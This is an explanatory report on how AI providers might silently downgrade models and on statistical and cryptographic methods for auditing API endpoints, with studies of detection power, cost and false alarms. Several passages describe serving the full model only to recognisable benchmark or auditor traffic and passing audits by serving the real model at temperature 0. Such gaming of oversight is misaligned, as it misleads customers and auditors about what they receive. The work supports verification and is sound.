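A matched-model price index compares each item's price only with earlier prices for the same item, so differences in quality should cancel out. This fails when an item changes but its label does not. An index that followed the name `chat-latest` through the autumn of 2026 would have treated several different snapshots as one product. If a model is silently downgraded and its price stays the same, the index shows no change.

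Hedonic regression treats a product as a bundle of characteristics and estimates what buyers pay for each one. A common form is

ln pᵢₜ = α + Σₖ βₖzᵢₖₜ + δₜ + εᵢₜ.

Here pᵢₜ is the price of product i in month t, and zᵢₖₜ is the amount of characteristic k it has, such as speed or a test score. The coefficient βₖ measures how much that characteristic adds to the price, δₜ is the change in prices since the first month for products of equal quality, and εᵢₜ is the part the equation does not explain. If β for a model's success rate were 2, a drop in the success rate from 80% to 70% would lower the expected logarithm of the price by 0.2. If the actual price stayed the same, customers would face a hidden price increase of about 22% for the quality they received, since e^0.2 ≈ 1.22.

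That calculation is only as accurate as the value of z. A statistician who copies the success rate from the model's release notes and never tests the endpoint again will miss the drop. Hedonic regression also has a second weakness that matters more for safety. The coefficient β measures what buyers pay for, so if they pay nothing extra for reliable refusals, the estimated β is about zero, and losing those refusals leaves the index where it was.

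Shrinking packages are easy to measure. If a $5 box of cereal goes from 500 grams to 450 grams, the price per 100 grams rises from $1.00 to $1.11, and agencies such as the US Bureau of Labor Statistics count that as an 11% price increase. The same calculation works for a subscription that keeps its price but allows fewer messages. Declining service is harder to measure. A hotel that cleans rooms less often still sells a night's stay, and there is no standard unit for the lost cleanliness. Statisticians usually record no price change unless they can put a value on the difference. A model that gives the same number of answers, but worse ones, is more like the hotel than the cereal.

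When users can tell success from failure, a quality cut can be measured as a rise in the price per solved task. Suppose each attempt costs $10 and the user tries again after every failure. At an 80% success rate, a solved task takes an average of 1/0.8 = 1.25 attempts and costs $12.50. If the success rate falls to 70%, the average cost rises 14% to $10/0.7 = $14.29, even though the list price is still $10.

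This assumes that retries succeed as often as first attempts and that the user spots every failure for free. Often neither is true. If each failure goes unnoticed and later does $200 of damage, raising the failure rate from 20% to 30% raises the expected damage per attempt from $40 to $60. That $20 increase is far more than the extra $1.79 per solved task. The customer's loss can therefore be many times the provider's saving, and depends heavily on what the customer uses the model for.

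### Sending undercover customers

Economists have measured cheating in credence goods by sending in customers who already know what is wrong. Henry Schneider loosened the battery cable of a used Subaru, drained some of the coolant, and took the car to 40 garages. At each one he told the same story about a car that sometimes would not start, and asked for a thorough inspection. According to the blog post *Should you trust your auto repair garage?* (2012), mechanics told him about the loose cable at 27 garages and about the low coolant, which can ruin an engine, at only 11. Ten garages recommended expensive and plainly unnecessary repairs, such as a new starter motor. *Reputation-Driven Adoption and Avoidance of Algorithmic Decision Aids in Credence Goods Markets* (2024) cites Schneider's work and puts the rate of undertreatment at around 75%.

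The experiment also varied whether the customer seemed likely to come back. According to the reputation argument, those who did should have received better service, but there was no significant difference.

Schneider acknowledged that some of the mechanics might have been incompetent rather than dishonest. In *What Drives Taxi Drivers?*, Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues (2011) studied taxi rides in Athens partly to avoid this problem, since a driver who takes a long detour to the right destination has rarely misjudged what the passenger needs. Three men in their late twenties, each carrying a hidden GPS logger, took taxis from the same stand to the same destination, leaving one or two minutes apart. One gave the destination in Greek. Another also spoke Greek, but said he was unfamiliar with the city and asked whether the driver knew the address. The third explained in English that he was unfamiliar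 with the city. The researchers used the recorded routes to calculate the length of any detour and the correct fare.

This draft covered 174 rides. Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues (2013) published the final version under the same title, and Balafoutas wrote on the publisher's blog that it covered 348 rides on 16 routes. Most drivers were honest, but detours were about twice as long for passengers who seemed not to know Athens as for apparent locals. About 20% of English speakers paid more than the correct fare, compared with about 5% of Greek speakers. The draft also found more cheating of passengers who looked rich, but the final results did not.

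Taxi drivers cheated on whatever the passenger seemed unable to check. People who didn't know the streets got detours, and those who didn't know the fare rules also got inflated bills. An AI provider could be similarly selective, because it sees every request before it decides how to answer. If it can recognise a well-known benchmark or an auditor's account, it can use the full model for those requests and something cheaper for everyone else. An audit therefore has to look like ordinary traffic, just as Schneider had to look like an ordinary motorist.

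Who pays also matters. In another taxi experiment, Sutter and co-authors had some passengers mention that their employer would reimburse the fare. Those passengers were about 13% more likely to pay too much. When a company buys AI access for its staff, the people who see the answers are often not the people who see the bill, so neither group can easily notice that quality has fallen while the price has stayed the same.

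Some field evidence is more encouraging about reputation. Rasch and Waibel analysed the national automobile association's checks of German garages and found that competition and competence made overcharging less likely, while weak finances and little concern for reputation made it more likely. *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices* (2023) found that online ratings helped customers find repairers who did suitable work at reasonable prices, especially on platforms that filtered out untrustworthy reviews. Public ratings of AI endpoints could plausibly help users choose between them in the same way, for faults that users can recognise.

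### Liability or proof?

Dulleck and colleagues changed the rules of a market in a laboratory experiment with 936 students, which field experiments can rarely do. In each group, four sellers and four buyers traded for 16 rounds. A buyer needed either a low-quality or a high-quality service, with equal probability, but did not know which. An adequate service was worth 10 points to the buyer, and an inadequate one was worth nothing. The low-quality service cost the seller 2 points and the high-quality one 6. Buyers saw the posted prices and decided whether to trade. The seller then learned what the buyer needed, chose which service to supply, and charged one of the two prices.

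The researchers switched four features on and off, which gave 16 versions of the market. Under liability, the seller had to supply a service good enough for the buyer's need. Under verifiability, the seller had to charge for the service actually supplied, so overcharging was impossible. With reputation, buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before. With competition, buyers could choose among the four sellers.

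Either liability or verifiability should have been enough to prevent fraud, but their results were very uneven. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020) describe the underlying theory, in which prices alone prevent fraud if a small set of assumptions holds. The table shows the share of the possible gains from trade that each market achieved. It omits the four versions that combined liability with verifiability, which achieved between 71% and 93%.

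| Rule | Neither reputation nor competition | Reputation only | Competition only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 18% | 27% | 13% | 14% |
| Verifiability | 16% | 30% | 34% | 46% |
| Liability | 84% | 72% | 92% | 96% |

With neither reputation nor competition, buyers who needed the high-quality service got the low-quality one (undertreatment) 53% of the time under no rule and 60% of the time under verifiability. Competition without a rule lowered prices and increased trade from 45% to 73%, but undertreatment also rose to 73%. In the basic markets without liability, buyers traded in 57% of rounds after receiving adequate service and in only 32% after being undertreated. Even so, 29% of sellers under no rule and 39% under verifiability supplied low quality in every round, while only 27% and 16%, respectively, always gave buyers what they needed.

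Verifiability failed because of the prices sellers posted. If the high-quality service costs 4 points more to supply and sells for 4 points more, the seller earns the same from either and has no motive to cheat. Only about 4% of the posted prices had that gap, although in theory buyers insist on it. About 95% had a narrower gap, which made the low-quality service more profitable. A flat-price AI subscription has no gap, because the customer pays the same for brief reasoning as for long reasoning. The provider therefore earns more from brief reasoning, whether or not anyone can verify how much reasoning was done.

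Proving which model ran is useful when customers know what they are supposed to get, as many software customers do because they order a specific model by name. Substituting a cheaper one is overcharging, which verifiability rules out. Proof helps much less when the provider's router decides which model a question needs. Even with a truthful receipt showing that a small model answered, a layperson would not know whether the question called for a large one.

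Liability in the experiment meant that the laboratory's software prevented sellers from supplying inadequate service. Nobody had to discover a failure, find a lawyer, or persuade a judge that the provider had caused the harm. The experiment is therefore good evidence that guaranteed quality makes these markets work, but it tells us little about whether any particular law would guarantee that quality.

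### Rare safety failures

The reputation argument, the price indexes and customer reviews all depend on somebody noticing that quality has dropped. That is a reasonable assumption for a coding tool that starts making frequent mistakes, but safety failures can be serious and still be too rare for buyers to notice a change.

Suppose a silent downgrade makes a model ten times as likely to give dangerous help, raising the rate from 1 to 10 in every 100,000 answers. Even if every dangerous answer counted as a failed task, the overall success rate would fall only from 80% to 79.991%. At $10 per attempt, the price of a solved task would rise by about a seventh of a cent. Someone who sends 1,000 ordinary requests after the downgrade would still have a 90% chance of never seeing a dangerous answer. They would review the model as favourably as before, and perhaps more favourably if the cheaper replacement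 is faster.

In the reputation formula, such a downgrade has a large T and a tiny L, meaning that few customers leave, and only after a long delay. If 0.1% of customers leave after a year, cheating is profitable once it saves about 0.8% of the margin. This matters even if the provider intends no harm, because the same incentives determine how much it spends on retesting safety after a change it made only to save money.

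Reputation can even reward firms for being lenient. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* found that California drivers, who choose where to have their vehicle emissions tested, were 30% more likely to return to a firm that had passed them than to one that had failed them. The tests are meant to protect everyone from air pollution, but the customer mainly wants to pass. AI users similarly dislike refusals, especially mistaken ones, so a provider may gain customers when its safeguards weaken.

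A penalty from outside the market can supply the missing cost. If a regulator discovers the downgrade after T months and imposes a fine F, cheating pays only if

s × ((1+r)^T − 1) > L × m + r × F.

With r = 1%, T = 6 and no customers leaving, the fine must be at least 6.15 times the monthly saving, which is everything the provider saved, plus interest. This assumes the regulator catches every downgrade. If it catches only one in ten, the fine must be ten times as large, or about five years' worth of savings.

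## Can outsiders detect a change from a model's answers alone?

A fine deters a provider only if somebody can detect the downgrade. Outsiders can see a model's answers and sometimes its log probabilities. This is often sufficient to tell that an endpoint has changed, but proving which model the endpoint is running is harder.

Identity verification means testing whether an endpoint serves the model it advertises. It requires a trusted copy of that model, called a reference model. Anyone with enough hardware can run an open-weight model as the reference, and a reseller's customer can use the developer's own endpoint. But nobody outside OpenAI has a trusted copy of GPT-6 Astra to check OpenAI's own endpoint against.

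Change detection compares an endpoint's current answers with its past ones, so it works on closed models too. It can't detect a downgrade that was already in place when the comparison began. If a host has served a 4-bit copy since the first day, a change detector uses that copy as its baseline.

### False alarms and missed changes

Both kinds of test start from a null hypothesis, the assumption that nothing is wrong. For identity verification, this is Cai and colleagues' condition for an honest provider, that P_actual equals P_spec for every prompt. For change detection, the endpoint's earlier distribution replaces P_spec. The tester computes a single number, the test statistic, from the collected answers, then calculates the p-value, which is the probability of getting a number at least that large if the null hypothesis were true. If the p-value falls below a chosen level, often 5%, the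 tester rejects the null hypothesis and raises an alarm.

A test at the 5% significance level raises a false alarm on an unchanged endpoint one time in 20, on average. That may be acceptable for a single audit, but a monitor that tests every hour would raise about 438 false alarms a year (8,760 × 0.05). A stricter level reduces false alarms but also reduces statistical power, the probability that the test detects a change of a given size. A power figure therefore means little without the false-alarm rate, and a clean result from a low-power test is weak evidence that the endpoint is unchanged.

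### Names, scores and writing style

The easiest check is to ask the model what it is. Cai and colleagues asked several open-weight models and their 8-bit copies such questions, 500 times each. The models gave only their family and developer, such as Gemma and Google DeepMind. When asked directly about their size or precision, they answered correctly less than 5% of the time. A system prompt telling the model that it was Meta's Llama usually changed the answer, although some models occasionally contradicted it. Asking for a name can expose a careless swap between families, but it won't reveal a swap to a smaller or quantized model from the same family.

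Benchmark scores measure quality more directly, but they are poor at distinguishing a model from its compressed copy. In Cai and colleagues' tests, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU and its 8-bit copy scored 77.8%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the copy scored higher than the original, 33.2% to 29.6%. A smaller Llama model lost more when compressed, falling from 20.4% to 15.2% on a mathematics benchmark. An auditor who sees a low score also has to rule out a high sampling temperature as the cause, and providers may not disclose the temperature they use.

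Running benchmarks repeatedly is expensive too. Chauvin and colleagues mention DailyBench, a project that tested five models four times a day. It cost $5 a day and stopped after 40 days.

Another approach is to train a classifier to recognise a model's style. Earlier classifiers told different models apart with about 98% accuracy, and larger from smaller models in one series with about 80%. Cai and colleagues tried to distinguish four models from their 8-bit copies by training four kinds of classifier on 10,000 answers from each version. Accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

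### Comparing many answers at once

A difference too small to see in one answer may still show up across hundreds. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collected answers to the same prompts from a reference model and an endpoint, then compared the similarity within each set with the similarity between the sets. Their statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

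Here y and y′ are two reference answers to the same prompt, z and z′ are two answers from the endpoint, and E is an average over pairs. The similarity k counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. Suppose two reference answers match at 20 positions on average, two endpoint answers match at 24, and a reference answer and an endpoint answer match at 19. The MMD is then 20 + 24 − 2 × 19 = 6. If both sets of answers came from the same model, all three averages would be about equal and the MMD would be close to 0.

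The tester shuffles the answers between the two sets many times, recalculating the MMD each time to see how large it can get by chance. In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as quantization and watermarking.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that served Meta's Llama models. Each audit cost less than $1. They flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit version, so that an ordinary choice of precision would not count as a failure. Eleven of the 31 failed. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. Together AI's endpoints passed every test. Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together AI, which they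 disclosed. These results are more than two years old and don't show how the same companies' endpoints perform today.

The method also works on resellers of closed models, with the developer's endpoint as the reference. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied it to three unofficial resellers and found that one reseller's GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini differed from the official versions on mathematics and science questions. The paper adds that passing the test would not have proved a reseller honest, because the test covers only the sampled answers.

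Other researchers had less success with equality testing. Cai and colleagues found that the test detected 8-bit copies of smaller models less than 20% of the time. For larger models, when only 20% of the answers came from the 8-bit copy, the detection rate fell to about 5%, the same as the false-alarm rate. Harmless formatting differences can also trigger the test. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, found that it flagged a Mistral endpoint at Hugging Face in every trial, apparently because the endpoint dropped the space at the start of each answer. When they restored the space, the test flagged the endpoint in 21% of trials.

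Their own test avoids comparing text position by position. For each of 100 prompts, the tester gets one answer from the endpoint and 100 from a local copy of the model. The local copy then scores all 101 answers. At each position it ranks every possible next token from most to least probable, and an answer's score depends on the ranks of the tokens it contains. If the endpoint runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the order of scores. Over n prompts, its percentiles r should therefore spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far they depart from that:

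ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎)²

Here, r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest percentile. If the percentiles are perfectly evenly spaced, every term in the sum is zero. If a model's word choices were unusual for the local copy, its percentiles would bunch towards one end, and ω² would grow.

Zhu and colleagues averaged the test's power over all substitution rates from 0% to 100%. The average was 39% to 64% for 4-bit copies of three models, but only 5% to 13% for 8-bit copies. Hidden system prompts designed to break a model's safety rules were much easier to detect, with averages of 86% to 90%. The tester needs the model's weights, so this test cannot check a closed model.

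### Honest providers also differ

An endpoint can fail these tests without substituting another model, because honest hosts choose their own temperatures, default system prompts and penalties for repeated words, usually without documenting them. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets the alarm threshold high enough that 16 to 19 legitimate configurations of the same model pass. At that threshold, adapted versions of the equality test and the rank-based test never detected a provider that substituted another model in 10% of 200 requests.

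Their alternative measures how much each answer would surprise the advertised model. The surprisal s of a token is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives it, so unlikely tokens score high. At each position t, the model's own probabilities also imply an expected surprisal Hₜ and a variance σₜ². The score of a whole answer is

z = Σₜ (sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σₜ σₜ²).

If an honest host uses a higher temperature, z rises for the whole batch of answers, while a substitute model produces a few answers that stand out. To correct for the host's settings, the tester first finds the temperature at which the batch's z values sum to roughly zero. The tester then counts the answers whose z is still above 3.

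The test raised false alarms at most 6.9% of the time on 26 endpoints with no sign of dishonesty. When 10% of answers came from a substitute model, the test detected the substitution with 200 requests at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. An audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges. But on long answers, the test almost always missed the previous version of the same Qwen model, served from its developer's own platform.

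Endpoints that openly served 4-bit weights also passed nearly every audit that used short answers, partly because Mei and colleagues counted compressed weights as a legitimate configuration. An auditor has to decide beforehand which variations are legitimate. When Mei and colleagues left repetition penalties out of the legitimate configurations, the test flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint 27% of the time.

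### Tracking log probabilities

Change detection avoids much of this trouble because a host's usual settings are part of its baseline. Chauvin and colleagues send the one-letter prompt "x", request a single token, and record the log probabilities of the likeliest candidates. They repeat this several times in each of two periods. If āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are candidate i's average log probabilities in the two periods, and there are n candidates, their statistic is

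S = (1/n) Σᵢ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|.

Shuffling the readings between the periods again shows how large S can get by chance. A short prompt is enough because quantization or retraining typically changes all of a model's weights, which shifts its answer to almost any prompt. Longer prompts of about 33 tokens improved the results by only about 1%.

Chauvin and colleagues compared three methods on 290 altered copies of five small open models. The table gives each method's AUC, the probability that it scores an altered copy higher than an unaltered one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The costs are for hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices.

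| Method | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 algebra questions from MMLU | 0.88 | $332 |
| Equality testing | 0.67 | $146 |
| Log probability tracking | 0.92 | $0.14 |

At that price, the researchers could check 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They did not know which endpoints had really changed, so they set a very strict rule that S had to exceed 1.0 and be at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They still found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, from seven of the ten providers. All but three involved open-weight models, which users might expect to be more stable because the weights are public. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

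When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius would not share details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Undisclosed changes therefore seem common, but most have no confirmed cause.

The main drawback is that most endpoints do not return log probabilities. Providers can also make the check more expensive by requiring longer outputs. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter. The check can also miss a change that affects only later tokens, such as a stronger tendency to end answers early, because the first token's probabilities may stay the same.

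### Why averaging helps one test and not the other

Cai and colleagues found that log probabilities varied between chips and software versions even under controlled conditions, and concluded that checks based on them were not accurate enough. Chauvin and colleagues saw fluctuations too, but their tracker works because it makes a different comparison.

Cai and colleagues compared readings from different environments, as a tester must when checking a provider against a local copy. These readings differ by a random amount and a fixed amount, and averaging shrinks only the random one. Suppose single readings fluctuate by about 0.1, and the tester's chips give values 0.1 higher than the provider's. The average of 24 readings fluctuates by only 0.1/√24, or about 0.02, so the fixed gap of 0.1 stands out and the tester may accuse a provider that runs the right weights.

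Chauvin and colleagues compare an endpoint with itself across two periods, so any fixed gap cancels out. Averaging makes real changes easier to see. Log probabilities are therefore good evidence that something has changed at an endpoint, but weaker evidence that it serves the wrong model. If the provider moves to new chips, the fixed gap may change, and the tracker may raise an alarm even if the weights haven't changed.

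### Prompts on which two tokens almost tie

For endpoints that return only text, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* introduces a method called B3IT, which relies on border inputs, short prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the model's first choice. If the model's scores for the two tokens differ by g, and all other tokens are far behind, the leading token has probability

1 / (1 + exp(−g/T)).

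When the top two tokens are exactly tied, the gap g between their logits is 0 and each has a 50% chance. Suppose a tiny change to the weights raises g to 0.01. The leading token's probability rises from 50% to 50.2% at a temperature of 1, but to 99.995% at a temperature of 0.001. For an ordinary prompt with a gap of 2, the same change would have no visible effect at low temperature because the leading token would be chosen either way.

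Exact ties should be extremely rare, but rounding and random variation in serving software make them common enough to use. The tester finds them by sending thousands of one-token prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeping those that get more than one answer. The researchers found at least one such prompt on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints.

The tester then sends each chosen prompt 50 times for a baseline and three times at every later check. A single prompt is weak evidence, because an unchanged model with two equally likely answers gives the same one all three times in a quarter of checks (2 × ½ × ½ × ½). B3IT therefore combines the results from five prompts.

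In tests on altered copies of nine small models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.90 and cost $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The next best text-only method, equality testing at temperature 0, reached 0.88 and cost $67 a year, about 30 times as much.

The researchers also checked 53 commercial endpoints daily for 23 days. They found eight changes, counting only those in which the new behaviour lasted at least four days. One matched a public notice that Together AI had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, on January 29, 2026. Chauvin's *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* describes the redirection as silent, though publicly announced. That is fair, because a customer who never read Together's changelog could keep requesting the old model by name without knowing it had been replaced.

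Neither of these cheap trackers suits GPT-6 Astra, because it offers no log probabilities and no custom temperature. B3IT also needs the first token that a model writes, so it failed on Amazon's gpt-oss endpoints, which hide the reasoning that comes before the answer.

### How many requests does an audit need?

A provider that substitutes a cheaper model on every request is easier to catch than one that does so occasionally. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) works out how many requests a tester needs to detect occasional substitution. In the paper's audit, IRIS, the tester requests random output from an endpoint, such as a string of 16 zeros and ones. Language models are poor at producing random output, and each model's attempts have their own patterns. A classifier trained on answers from known models marks an answer as a "tell" if it looks untypical of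 the advertised model. IRIS requires a trusted endpoint for comparison but no access to weights, so testers can use it to check resellers of closed models.

Suppose the substitute writes a share e of the answers, and each of its answers is a tell with probability q. A single request then exposes it with probability eq. The chance that m requests all fail to do so is (1 − eq)^m, which is at most exp(−eqm). If the tester accepts a chance d of missing the substitute, the number of requests needed is

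m = ln(1/d) / (eq).

Zhang and colleagues tried this with a small Qwen3 model, using the 16-bit version as the advertised model and a 4-bit copy as the substitute. When they asked for a string of 16 zeros and ones, q was 0.42. If 10% of the answers come from the copy and the tester accepts a 5% chance of seeing no tell, m = ln(20) / (0.1 × 0.42) = 71.3, so the tester needs 72 requests.

For a different prompt, which asked for one number from a range of 100, q was 0.06, so the formula gives 500 requests. That estimate is too low, because the classifier had relied on the length and format of the answers. When the researchers removed that information, q fell to 0, so no number of requests would have been enough.

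The table gives the number of requests needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one tell. Zhang and colleagues measured a q of 1 for a larger Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights, so quantization may be easier to detect in bigger models.

| Share of answers from the substitute | q = 1 | q = 0.42 | q = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10 | 24 | 167 |
| 10% | 30 | 72 | 500 |
| 1% | 300 | 714 | 4,993 |

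These figures ignore false alarms. Zhang and colleagues worked with a false-positive rate of about 5% per answer. At that rate, an honest endpoint would produce at least one tell in 72 requests 97.5% of the time (1 − 0.95⁷²), so a single tell does not prove that the model has changed.

The tester then compares the rate of tells with the 5% expected from an honest endpoint. With the good prompt and 10% substitution, the rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 42% = 8.7%. By the usual normal approximation, the tester needs about 500 requests to distinguish the two rates with a 5% risk of error in each direction. With the poor prompt, the rate is 5.1%, and the tester needs about half a million requests.

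A stricter definition of a tell could bring the number of requests back towards 72, although it might also lower q. For 72 requests to produce a false tell no more than 5% of the time, false tells would have to occur in fewer than about 1 in 1,400 honest answers. To establish that with 95% confidence, a tester would need to collect about 4,300 answers from the trusted endpoint before the audit and find no tells in them.

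Zhang and colleagues also simulated dishonest gateways by mixing answers from 17 commercial models. When a substitute model answered 30% of 80 requests, IRIS detected it 85% of the time on average, excluding 54 of the 272 pairs of models that were too hard to tell apart. Zhang and colleagues did not try to detect reduced reasoning effort, arguing that a gateway that bills by the token earns nothing extra from it. That argument does not apply to flat-price subscriptions.

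### Mixed traffic and recognisable tests

Mixed traffic weakens all of these methods, because most of the answers a tester collects come from the right model. When a test compares averages, halving the substitute's share of the traffic also halves the difference, so the tester needs roughly four times as many answers to detect it.

Accidental changes can affect just as small a share of requests. Anthropic's routing fault of August 2025 at first affected about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests. If each faulty answer had a 0.42 probability of revealing the fault, a tester would have needed 892 requests for a 95% chance of seeing a revealing answer. This calculation also assumes that every request had the same independent chance of reaching the faulty servers. But follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so a tester who sent many messages in one conversation could easily have missed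 the fault.

Tests are also weaker if a provider can recognise them and treat them differently. Benchmark questions, one-letter prompts and requests for random digits are all easy to recognise. Zhu and colleagues used questions from real users for this reason, but did not check whether a provider could still recognise them.

Chauvin and colleagues argue that giving test requests special treatment could create detectable inconsistencies elsewhere and, if discovered, would damage a provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update. Still, outsiders can't rule out such treatment without the provider's cooperation, for example through secure hardware or a shared random seed.

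### What an alarm leaves open

The cheap trackers are useful because they react to almost any change, but this also means that an alarm is little evidence of whether the model got better or worse. Log probability tracking cannot distinguish a retrained model from the same model running on a new chip. One of the 37 suspected changes was probably a superficial change to the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. The redirection at Together AI replaced a model with a newer one about twice the size, which may well have been an improvement for many customers.

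The size of the difference is only a rough guide to its importance. Gao and colleagues found that their statistic accounted for about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences between endpoints on a set of programming problems. Some pairs of endpoints produced very different text but were almost equally accurate, often because both got nearly every problem wrong.

An alarm is even less informative about safety. A model's reply to the letter "x", or its choice of random digits, does not show whether it still refuses to help with a weapon. An alarm lets a customer know when to test again, but the customer still has to test ability and safety separately. The safety tests may need far more answers if dangerous failures are rare.

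## Can a provider prove which model it is running?

A provider can prove a good deal about what it runs if it is willing to share its random seeds or internal calculations, use particular chips, or do a lot of extra computing. With the provider's help, a verifier can check individual answers, whereas outside tests have to compare distributions of answers.

### Sharing the random seed

A model's choice of tokens looks random only to someone who doesn't know the seed, the number that starts the software's random-number generator. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, built a test on this fact, which they call Token-DiFR. Much serving software picks a token by adding a random number gᵢ to each token's score zᵢ, scaled by the temperature T, and taking the token with the largest total:

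zᵢ + T × gᵢ

The random numbers follow the Gumbel distribution, so each token wins with exactly the probability the model assigns it. A verifier with the weights and the seed can reproduce the random numbers and work out which token should have won. The test score is that token's total minus the total of the token the provider returned, so it is 0 when the two tokens match.

Suppose two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, T is 1, and the seed gives random numbers of 0.3 and 1.8. The totals are 2.3 and 2.8, so the model should return the second token. A 4-bit copy of the model might score the tokens 2.4 and 0.8, giving totals of 2.7 and 2.6, and return the first token. The verifier then records a gap of 2.8 − 2.3 = 0.5.

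Rounding differences between chips change some tokens even when the provider is honest, but more than 98% match. The verifier therefore averages the gap over many tokens. It can run the finished text through the model in one pass, which often processes three to five times as many tokens per second as generating the answer again.

Karvonen and colleagues report that Token-DiFR detects 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. This AUC compares batches of tokens from the altered model with batches from an unaltered one. It averages over every possible alarm threshold, including those with far too many false alarms, so the researchers also calculated a stricter AUC that counts only thresholds with a false-alarm rate below 1%. The table shows both for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of their three models. The KV cache stores a model's intermediate results for earlier tokens, and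 keeping it in 8 bits is milder compression than storing the weights in 4 bits.

| Tokens checked | 4-bit weights, AUC | 4-bit weights, strict AUC | 8-bit KV cache, AUC | 8-bit KV cache, strict AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.978 | 0.792 | 0.832 | 0.537 |
| 300 | 0.999 | 0.977 | 0.922 | 0.587 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.718 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.930 |

To detect 4-bit weights with few false alarms, a verifier should therefore check about 1,000 tokens, which is only a page or two of text. A rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 was much harder to detect on this model, with an AUC of 0.77 after 10,000 tokens. A few thousand tokens were enough to detect it when the verifier used the same kind of chip and software as the provider.

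The seed also makes cheating harder. A provider can adjust the temperature of a 4-bit copy until its answers are, on average, as probable under the real model as honest ones. This made a test based on that average little better than guessing, but Token-DiFR still detected the copy.

Token-DiFR can also catch sampling faults, such as the 2025 bug that made Anthropic's servers drop the most likely token. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a sampler that ignored the model's probabilities for 1% of tokens. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, simple averaging missed the mildest version, in which the sampler picked one of the top two tokens at random. A score that counted only the rarest, largest gaps separated this version perfectly from correct sampling with 10,000 tokens.

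This test requires little of the provider, which has to accept a seed from the customer and disclose how it samples. But only someone who holds the weights can verify the proof. With speculative decoding, the provider would also have to record how it chose each token, and the researchers have not tested that version.

Customers can already check hosts of open models without help by using temperature 0, where the seed has no effect. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts to each of five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B. Groq's answers were close to the 16-bit reference and SiliconFlow's were close to the 8-bit one, as each company advertised. Answers from Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older prompt format and system prompt, which probably explains much of their difference. A dishonest host could pass this audit by serving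 the real model only at temperature 0, so checking ordinary traffic still requires the seed.

### Sending internal values

Two models can produce the same token through quite different calculations, and Token-DiFR provides little evidence of the difference when they do. Activation-DiFR compares the calculations directly. At each token, the model produces a list of thousands of internal numbers, its activations. The provider compresses this list to a few numbers by multiplying it by a random matrix that the verifier also knows, and sends the result with the answer. The verifier runs the same text through its own copy of the model, compresses the activations in the same way, and measures the distance between the two results. Random compression roughly preserves distances, so a large difference in the activations remains detectable.

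With two tokens, this method detected 4-bit weights in Qwen3-30B-A3B with an AUC of 0.9997, or 0.985 by the stricter measure. With four tokens, both scores were 1.0000. The provider has to modify its serving software, but the extra data can be less than a byte per token.

Activation-DiFR is weaker evidence than Token-DiFR of which model wrote the text. A provider could write an answer with a cheap model, run the finished text through the real one, and send the real model's activations. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this saves nothing because the provider still has to run the real model. But by their own estimate, a model processes finished text faster than it generates text token by token, so the provider could still save something. They recommend using both tests where the stakes are high.

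### Hardware that vouches for its software

A customer without the weights could instead rely on a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that isolates programs and data from the machine's owner. Cai and colleagues describe how a provider could run a model inside one. The method depends on hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if even one bit of the file does.

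When the machine starts, the processor hashes the core of the operating system and its startup settings, producing a hash called a measurement. A startup program checks the contents of the disk, and the program that runs the model then checks the hash of the weights. The processor signs a report containing the measurement, using a key that can be traced to the chip's manufacturer. In remote attestation, the customer checks that signature and compares the measurement with the value expected for the published software. The attested program also has its own encryption key, so customers can check that they are talking to it and not to something the provider has put in between. A large model needs this protection on both the main processor and the AI accelerator, with an encrypted link between them.

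Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one Nvidia H100 accelerator. With 64 simultaneous requests, throughput fell 2.9%, from 971 to 943 tokens per second, and the wait for the first token rose from 68 to 79 milliseconds. With a single request, throughput fell 15%, from 117 to 99 tokens per second. A busy provider might accept a 3% loss, although a test on one chip is weak evidence about models that run across dozens of them.

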